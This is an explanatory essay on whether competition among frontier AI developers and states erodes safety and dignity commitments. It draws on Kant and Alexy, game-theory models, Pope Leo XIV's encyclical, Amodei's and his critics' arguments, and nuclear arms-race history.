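# Competition in frontier AI and human dignity: the argument, the arms-race models and the record

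## The question and the terms it uses

A small number of companies, backed by their governments, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People in the field call both the systems and the companies frontier AI. Many of the competitors have also accepted limits on what they will do with AI. These commitments include public promises, contract terms, internal policies and laws. Critics argue that the competition weakens them, and that human dignity, the equal worth of every person, suffers as a result. Whether the competition and human dignity can coexist is partly a matter of ethics and game theory, but it depends mostly on what companies and states do once keeping a commitment works against their interests.

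Suppose a company has promised that outside testers will get two months with each new model before release. A rival gives its testers one week, ships a comparable model and starts taking the company's customers. Or suppose a state has ruled out drones that pick and kill their targets without a human decision, and learns that a neighbour is building them. Each must now decide whether to keep its limit.

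### Who competes, and for what

In late 2026 the leading companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are some months behind, though estimates of the gap vary. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (which anyone can download, and the strongest of which are mostly Chinese) have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

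In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down, since the present gap may be the wrong number for deciding whether to do so. They distinguish between the capability that Chinese laboratories produce with their own chips, talent and data and the capability they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the second part is large, a US slowdown would also slow the Chinese laboratories, and the United States would lose less of its lead than the present gap suggests.

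AI companies compete for customers and capital, and governments compete for economic growth and military strength. This competition is a race to the extent that it rewards reaching a goal before a rival does. It becomes an arms race when states build up military power in response to one another, often because a step that makes one state feel safer makes the other feel less safe (the security dilemma).

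### What human dignity means

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 names the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of all people as the foundation of freedom, justice and peace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word usually meant high rank before about 1830–1850 and had no stable use as a name for an unearned worth that everyone shares. Eurac Research counts over 80 percent of the world's states as now referring to dignity in their constitutions, but warns that they may not all mean the same thing by it, giving China as an example.

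Kant's idea of dignity matters most for a question about competition. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that "everything has either a price or a dignity". A thing has a price if an equivalent can replace it, whereas a thing with dignity has no equivalent, so no gain can make up for its loss. This underlies his rule that one must always treat people as ends and never *merely* as means. The word "merely" matters because an employer can use an employee's labour without wronging anyone, but a person who borrows on a lying promise uses the lender for a purpose the lender could not share. Kant gives fidelity in promising as an example of something with inner worth, and says that skill and industry have only a market price.

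Some scholars deny that Kant based the duty of respect on an inner value at all, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall traces the link between dignity and rights to Samuel Pufendorf, a century before Kant. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept that adds nothing to respect for persons or their autonomy. Her complaint has some force when people call anything they dislike a violation of dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Adam Etinson with one answer, that dignity picks out a particular class of wrongs. Slavery and torture are obvious violations of human dignity, whereas a slap in the face is an affront but not obviously a violation.

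Lawyers disagree about whether dignity is an absolute limit or a very weighty interest that can still be balanced against others. The drafters of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights chose the language of a limit. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* gives the Charter's text, which makes dignity "inviolable", and the official explanation, which adds that states must respect dignity even where they restrict a right. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied such a limit when it struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. According to the court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as "mere objects", even if they have only minutes to live. For a plane carrying only the attackers, the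 court did weigh interests and found that saving lives could justify the use of force.

Alexy (2015), in *Human Dignity and Proportionality Analysis*, shows that the same court has not always kept to the strict line. In 1978 it allowed the authorities to change an accused man's hair and beard by force before showing him to witnesses, because the intrusion was slight and the public interest in solving crimes outweighed it. Alexy thinks weighing is correct, and offers a formula for it:

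weight of dignity relative to the competing interest = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

On each side, *I* is the potential loss to that interest and *W* is its abstract importance, each scored 1, 2 or 4. *R* is the reliability of the underlying claims, scored 1, ½ or ¼. Suppose a government wants to track every citizen's movements because a rival state may be gaining an edge by doing so. With invented scores, a serious intrusion (4), a high abstract weight (4) and certain facts (1) multiply to 16 on the dignity side. A serious loss (4), a middling abstract weight (2) and a merely plausible forecast (½) multiply to 4 on the security side, so dignity outweighs security by four to one. If the intrusion were moderate (2) and the threat certain (1), each side would come to 8.

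If dignity is an absolute limit, nothing a competitor does can excuse crossing it. A competitor's conduct counts only if dignity is an interest to be weighed, and it counts for less when little is known about it. Alexy's rule is that the more serious an interference is, the more certain the premises supporting it must be. Claims about what a competitor will build next year rarely meet that standard.

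### Safety commitments and dignity commitments

Safety commitments aim to prevent accidents and catastrophe through measures such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, and pausing when safeguards fall short. Dignity commitments protect people from what AI can do to them when it works exactly as its owner intends, such as mass surveillance, automated killing, or decisions about benefits or liberty with no right of appeal. A developer that breaks a safety commitment usually saves time, whereas breaking a dignity commitment more often brings in a customer, which may be a government.

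Catastrophes and violations of dignity also differ in who bears the harm. A catastrophe would strike people who had no part in the race, so a competitor that takes a risk bears only a fraction of the expected harm. Economists call such harm to others an externality. If skipping a test earns a company $1 billion and adds a 1 percent chance of $1,000 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. A company that would bear a hundredth of that damage still expects to gain $900 million. Violations of dignity tend to have identifiable victims, who are often too weak to hold anyone accountable.

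The two kinds overlap in autonomous weapons, which can kill a person no human chose to kill, whether they malfunction or work as intended. They may also overlap in catastrophic risk, because someone who gambles with other people's lives for a commercial lead seems to use those people as means. The German judgment does not settle this, since it concerned intentional killing, and people routinely impose risks on one another without anyone calling it an assault on dignity. The size of the risk presumably matters, as does whether the people who bear it had any say.

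### The erosion argument

The claim that competition wears commitments down has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Restraint costs time or money.
2. The ground that a restrained competitor loses goes to less careful rivals.
3. Each competitor knows this, and expects the others to act on it.
4. Therefore commitments weaken, unless something binds all the competitors at once.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage briefly summarizes the argument in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*: AI is hard to make safe and being first has benefits, so developers will cut corners. In a 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV made a moral case against competition for dominance.

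Release dates, testing times and lost contracts are evidence for or against the first premise. Brundage notes that by 2025 companies typically reported external tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that better procedures explain part of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have known about.

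The second premise is harder to test, and people often take it for granted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual warning that those who abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. But the premise fails if customers prefer the careful company, or if the rival that gains is just as careful. Testing it requires market shares, measurements like those of the US–China gap, and a comparison of how the rivals behave.

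The best evidence for the third premise is what competitors write down. Brundage notes that the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. That proves the expectation existed, but not that anyone acted on it.

Formal models test whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and experiments test whether people behave as the models predict. Only the historical record can show whether commitments weakened and whether common rules held up better than unilateral promises. Even a sound argument would not settle whether a slower race is safer. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the greater danger is a long, uncertain period before very powerful AI arrives, when states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it.

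### Two games

Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, a company and a rival each choose whether to keep or drop a limit. The first number in each cell ranks the outcome for the company and the second for the rival, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

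| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps the limit, the company gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops the limit, the company gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. The company does better by dropping the limit in either case, and the same reasoning applies to the rival. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to drop the limit and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both kept it.

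In the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, a player prefers mutual restraint to a lead over a restrained rival. Mutual restraint therefore has a payoff of 4 and the lead a payoff of 3, the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Stag hunt | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Company drops it** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both keep the limit and one where both drop it. The company's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the ranks are treated as actual payoffs and *p* is the chance that the rival keeps the limit, keeping it yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and dropping it yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Keeping it is better whenever *p* is above one half.

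The games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, credible information is enough. If inspectors can show each side that the other is keeping the limit, neither has a reason to drop it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, because a company that is certain of its rival's restraint gains most by defecting. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of 2 on whoever drops the limit would change them enough. Dropping it would then yield 2 instead of 4 if the rival kept the limit, and 0 instead of 2 if the rival dropped it, so keeping it would be better in either case. Where the same rivals meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can sometimes replace the fine.

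*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister gets the best outcome by speeding up work on autonomous weapons while a neighbouring rival holds back. If the minister feared uncontrollable weapons more than a lost advantage, the same situation would be a stag hunt.

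*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each state wants security, defined as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, each state does as little of it as it can, and the equilibrium has less safety than would be best for the world as a whole. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but this measure of security leaves out the losses from a catastrophe that hits both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes how it ranks the outcomes. It argues that racing raises the risks to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it may not serve the racer's own interest.

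The payoffs can also give players no reason for restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option earn 2 each in a round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and the players have nothing to gain by agreeing to be safe. The dilemma appears only when the risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 in total, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both do better if both are safe once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent.

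### Five questions for the record

A company that weakens a promise and cites a competitor may be giving its real reason, or it may have wanted the change anyway and found a respectable excuse. Five questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. **What did the company or state promise?** The exact wording matters, including any clause that already allowed a retreat.
2. **Which rival did it point to?** A named competitor with a known product is better evidence than "others" or "our adversaries".
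3. **What changed?** New wording may leave conduct as it was, and conduct can shift while the wording stays.
4. **Was competition the cause, or only the stated reason?** It helps to know whether the rival moved first, whether a new government or a large contract explains the timing equally well, and whether others under the same pressure held firm.
5. **If any part of the promise survived, what held it in place?** A court, a contract, the staff or a rule common to all competitors might each have done so, and a promise may also survive simply because nobody has yet offered enough to break it.

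## Pope Leo XIV's argument against competition for dominance, and the replies

On 15 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the date marked 135 years since *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour. Leo XIII had already addressed competitive pressure in that letter, arguing that a wage can be unjust even when the worker agreed to it, because a worker who accepts harsh terms for fear of something worse is a victim of force. Leo XIV is concerned with competition for dominance in AI, among companies as well as states.

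### The argument from paragraph 104 to paragraph 110

Leo begins by denying that technology is neutral (104). This rules out the familiar defence that a developer only supplies a tool and the user alone is responsible for what happens with it. For example, someone decides what a program that scores job applicants will measure before any employer runs it. Leo then requires that responsibility be traceable (105), so that a person who loses a job or a benefit because of a system's output can find out who made the decisions behind it.

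Leo argues that a slower pace can be a form of responsible care (106). He also holds that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values and intentions people give them, is not enough if only a few people decide what those values are (107). A system that obeyed a handful of executives might pass every technical test of alignment and still not meet this standard. He says the world must "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from military, economic and cognitive competition (110). His use of the term therefore covers companies racing for market share as well as weapons.

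The earlier paragraphs help explain why Leo goes as far as disarmament. Traceable responsibility, a slower pace and a wider circle of decision-makers all take time or control away from a competitor, so competition gives everyone a reason to neglect them. Disarmament would remove that reason. It is also much harder to achieve, because a company that can slow down on its own still needs its rivals' cooperation to end the race.

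The argument therefore needs international rules, and the later chapters discuss those rules and war. The Holy See already had a position on autonomous weapons, and states are still negotiating over them at the United Nations. In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to work towards a ban on autonomous weapons.

The Vatican invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the competing developers, to the presentation on 25 May. He acknowledged there that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, according to the US bishops' conference report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). He concluded that the laboratories need informed critics from outside. His testimony is useful because he is inside the race, but he spoke in general terms and identified no decision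 that competition changed.

### Causes, attitudes and power

Leo argues that competition causes violations of dignity, that the competitive outlook is itself degrading because it means valuing people by their output, and that concentrated power is wrong whoever holds it. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others.

The causal claim can be tested against what companies and states did with their commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example of the pressure in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons, and in some models they make up close to 5 percent of the running cost. Nothing obliges companies to keep such classifiers, so Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which they drop them to save money. His example is a forecast, and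 it concerns a safety measure. Competition is clearly not the only cause of violations of dignity. Amodei also cites China's use of AI to repress the Uyghurs, and a government can want to control its own population without having a foreign rival.

Whether the competitive outlook is degrading is mostly a moral question. Researchers could find out whether people in highly competitive companies come to treat others as instruments, but they couldn't establish by survey that a person's worth is independent of output. Leo derives that claim from the belief that God created human beings in his image. A secular reader can reach it from Kant's distinction between price and dignity. An obvious objection is that people compete all the time without denying each other's worth, as when chess players try to beat opponents they usually respect.

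The objection works for chess but is weaker for an economy in which people's standing depends on being useful. Amodei argues that democracy rests in part on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if AI removes that need. He also worries that people with lower cognitive ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. If governments and employers respect people mainly because they need them, they may stop doing so once machines produce more. This argument doesn't depend on theology, and it seems to be the best reason for taking Leo's complaint about output seriously.

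The claim about power also has a secular counterpart. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a person at the mercy of a kind master is still unfree. On this view, a single company or state with unchecked control of superintelligence would wrong everyone else even if it governed well. Someone who rejects Pettit's definition can still ask how often unchecked rulers have governed well.

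The causal claim and the claim about power can support opposite policies. Merging all the competitors into one project would end the race but create the concentration of power that Leo condemns. Anyone who accepts both claims therefore has to favor either common rules for many developers or one project whose control is very broadly shared.

A secular reader can accept Leo's conclusion without his theology, but still needs some moral premises. The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a precedent. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people of opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. A reader who thinks dignity can be weighed against other interests needs further argument, because for that reader the case for disarmament depends on what would happen if some competitors disarmed and others did not.

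### The argument that democracies must lead

Amodei thinks an authoritarian lead in AI would be a disaster for dignity. He argues that dictatorships are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Armed drones that need no operators would remove that limit, as would AI that reads all of a country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Personalised propaganda could then win over people who would otherwise resist. Amodei fears that such a regime would be extremely difficult to overthrow.

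In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He expects the lead to grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Nuclear weapons might not deter the leader, since its AI could learn to find submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and other countries could join once they met that standard.

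Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added that a country one or two years ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, whereas a country two months ahead has almost no time to spare. If he is right, a comfortable democratic lead would serve both safety and dignity, and a close race would be the worst outcome.

The size of the lead is the weakest point. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities make up the lead, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. Amodei's comparison assumes a three-year gap, while Epoch AI estimates the gap between the best open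 and closed models at four months. Amodei can answer that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that a self-reinforcing lead would grow. Both answers are about the future, and the second assumes that no bottleneck in chips, power or experiments would slow the leader.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics, because whoever first builds an AI that nobody can control loses along with everyone else. Bauschard similarly finds it odd to assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant. Amodei takes the danger of losing control seriously and has called for slower development since September.

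Even a successful strategy might do little for the people most exposed to repression. Amodei concedes that several powers could hold each other in check while each represses its own population. A democratic lead would protect people in democracies from conquest, but it would help people in China only if the coalition could also change how their government treats them, which is a much more ambitious goal than staying ahead.

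### Breaking rights in order to protect them

Amodei would limit what democracies may do to win. He argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, but considers autonomous weapons a harder case because they have legitimate uses in defence, such as protecting Ukraine. His June essay also proposes laws, including ones to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home and end the government's bulk purchases of citizens' data from private companies. He suggests that courts might hold an off switch for the weapons.

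Without such laws, the limit depends largely on the government in power, and Amodei himself notes that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. The wording is also weak because it compares a democracy with its adversaries, when a practice can violate dignity whether or not an autocracy uses it.

Suppose a government says that it must violate dignity this once, because losing would be worse. If dignity is an absolute limit, the government may not, as in the German hijacking case. Alexy's formula permits some violations. Because dignity is at stake on both sides, its abstract weight cancels out, and each side's score is the seriousness of the harm multiplied by the reliability of the claims about it. A serious and certain violation scores 4 × 1 = 4. The authoritarian victory it is supposed to prevent is just as serious but only plausible, so it scores 4 × ½ = 2, and the violation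 is not justified. A moderate violation would score 2 and tie, and a slight one would score 1 and be justified.

Supporters of a democratic lead could rightly reply that the formula has no term for how many people suffer or for how long, and a permanent global dictatorship would be extreme on both counts. They would still have to show that violating rights helps to win the race. Often it would not, since spying on its own citizens does little to help a country train a better model. Also, if a state may violate rights whenever it believes its rival would do worse, the rival may reason the same way, and both populations lose their protection before either state has won.

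### Many competitors, and the victims of delay

Other defenders of competition care less about who leads than about how many compete. If several companies offer comparable systems, none can dictate terms to its customers or decide alone what an AI will say about politics. An engineer who objects to a project can take a job elsewhere, and rivals have an incentive to publicise each other's faults. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen similarly argued that start-ups and open-source developers should be free to compete, so that a few large companies could not form a cartel under government protection. A shared rule might produce such a cartel if only the largest companies could afford to follow it.

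This is a strong objection to any plan for a single AI project, and Leo's own claim about power supports it. But having many suppliers also makes any one supplier's refusal less effective. A government that wants a surveillance tool can go to another company if the first refuses, and if every company expects this, refusing seems to achieve nothing except losing the contract. Competition does much less to protect the people a product targets than it does to protect customers who can switch suppliers.

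Amodei's example of several repressive powers balancing one another shows a similar limit among states. Having some of the capability themselves would help individuals. Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. Competition might make such access cheaper, but a right to it would have to come from law.

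One reply is that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) goes further, describing deaths as a form of murder if AI would have prevented them had it not been slowed down.

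The risk of delay and the risk of catastrophe can be roughly compared by expected deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, far too generously, that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, so that a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would still reduce expected deaths overall if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold is about 0.07 points. The argument from delay therefore holds only if slowing down does very little for safety, which might be the case if, for example, a less careful rival took the lead.

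Developing AI models sooner does not always bring cures to patients sooner. Amodei reports that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload that process unless governments reform it. If drugs are already waiting for approval, a model that arrives six months earlier mostly adds to the number waiting.

Deaths from delay also differ from most violations of dignity. If a patient dies while a company finishes its tests, nobody has used the patient as a means to anything. But the patient had no say in the delay, and a slowdown that gave no weight to sick people's lives would disrespect them in a different way.

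### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics doubt that the race is mainly about security or medicine. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race with China was once used mostly to resist regulation, and now also brings direct investment, subsidies and export controls that favour the dominant companies. In *The Big AI State* (2026), Brian J. Chen describes how the Trump administration is weakening environmental and permitting rules to get data centres built and trying to block state regulation of AI, while also pursuing an industrial policy for technological dominance. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* calls the result a corporate takeover of state capacity. If these critics are right, the race is concentrating power with public help, and competition looks much less likely to spread it.

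One test of the criticism is whether a policy would help the United States in a race at all. Faster permits for data centres plausibly would. But Chen also reports that the administration rolled back executive orders that gave guidance on harms such as algorithmic discrimination. The race looks more like an excuse for that rollback, because it is hard to see how an unfair hiring or lending system gives the United States an edge over China.

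The same premise can also justify opposite policies. Some people defend selling advanced chips to China by arguing that spreading American technology helps America win. Amodei thinks the sales would give an autocracy the means to build a totalitarian state, and compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea while boasting that Boeing made the casings. Each position also serves a commercial interest, since chip makers gain from the sales and American model developers gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

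But people can believe in the race without profiting from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the idea's influence to officials and advisers such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. They feared that very powerful AI would come soon and suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. The argument also doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a bill.

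Critics distrust Anthropic for different reasons. The technology news site The Decoder reports that some accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration authorities track migrants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. These criticisms do not show that Amodei's warnings are false, and Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry police itself, much as Leo objects in paragraph 107 to a few people deciding for everyone else.

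## The nuclear arms race and whether AI competition resembles it

The idea that rivals drive each other to arm is much older than AI. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to express it in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He gave two countries arms levels *x* and *y*, and described how fast each level changes:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

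d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

In each equation, the first term represents the country's reaction to its rival's arms, and the second represents how the cost of its own arms slows its buildup. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

Arms levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that cost restrains the two countries more than fear drives them. If *ab* is smaller than *kl*, the levels can grow without limit. Suppose both countries start with no arms and have a grievance of 10. In the stable case, cost has a weight of 2 and fear a weight of 1, so *ab* = 4 and *kl* = 1. The runaway case swaps the weights, so *ab* = 1 and *kl* = 4.

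| Arms of each country | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 0 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| **Runaway** | 0 | 17.2 | 63.9 | 190.9 | no limit |

Countries that are content with each other can still end up in a race. If *g* and *h* are −10 in the runaway case and both countries start with 11 units of arms, each adds 2×11 − 11 − 10 = 1 unit a year at first, and more each year after that. If they had started with 9 units, they would have disarmed. Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggression is defensive.

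Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the yearly increase grew almost in a straight line with total spending, as the model predicts for a runaway arms race, but the line runs through only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that a powerful arms industry in each country could produce the same curve without either side reacting to the other. Later studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

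### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term security dilemma in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, identified two conditions that make it worse. One is that attack has the advantage over defence, so a state that waits to learn its rival's intentions may lose. The other is that offensive and defensive weapons look alike, so a state that arms only to protect itself cannot show this. If defence has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, states can protect themselves without alarming others.

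It isn't always obvious which weapons are defensive. At a summit in June 1967, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara reasoned that each country deterred attack by being able to retaliate. A shield that stopped the retaliation would make it safer for its owner to strike first, so the other side would build more missiles to get through it.

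The political scientist Charles Glaser has objected that making a rival less secure can be worthwhile, for instance if it deters an attack. The security dilemma is a trap only if the rival's response leaves the first state no better off, which depends partly on how well each side knows what the other is building.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe it was building a large lead in missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the forecast that US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

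| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, and assumed it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was cumbersome and needed fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for a better design. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production. CIA analysts worked out that a large missile force would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and were baffled to find no trace of them. The Air Force concluded that the agencies were looking in the wrong places.

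Satellite photographs, available from August 1960, and documents from the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky settled most of the dispute. The US intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the United States had never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union. It adds that the Air Force and John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign both benefited from the high numbers, though it finds their motives hard to establish.

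The false estimate affected what the United States built. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* counts about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the country started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. But the build-up continued after the estimate was corrected. In December 1962, more than a year later, McNamara advised Kennedy to take the number of weapons the country needed, "double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By the time of McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines.

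Later in the 1960s, American forecasts of the Soviet buildup were more often too low than too high, so countries in an arms race do not always exaggerate their rival's strength. The Soviet Union also did not simply react to the United States. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built up whether or not the Americans did. If he was right, grievance or domestic pressure drove the Soviet buildup more than American weapons did, and American restraint would have done little to slow it.

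### How the superpowers came to limit their weapons

The two superpowers first tried restraint without a treaty, observing an informal moratorium on nuclear tests with Britain from late 1958. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, citing Western military preparations over Berlin and France's tests, which had begun the year before. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. The moratorium had lasted almost three years, although only the expected reaction of the other side deterred each from testing.

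The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did much better. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect with its own instruments. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three, so the treaty left underground tests out. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did little to slow the race, but it greatly reduced the fallout on people around the world who had no say in the testing.

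Satellites made the next agreements possible. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so both competed by putting several warheads on each missile, which the agreement allowed. They did not accept inspectors on their own soil until 1987, under a treaty that eliminated 2,692 shorter-range missiles.

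The best evidence for the importance of verification is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union also signed this treaty in 1972, then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. By contrast, when the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the missile-defence treaty, American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

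Verification was necessary for these agreements, but probably not enough to produce them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and each wanted to avoid inferiority. Time's *Defense* reported that McNamara told the Senate the test ban was "a product of Western strength". Kosygin rejected limits on missile defences in 1967, but his government accepted them five years later, when both countries had large missile forces and saw less to gain from such defences.

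### Whether arms races lead to war

In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers since 1816. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes accompanied by an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics noted that he had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few unusual events dominated the result. Paul Diehl, using different measures, found that about a quarter of disputes with a mutual build-up led to war.

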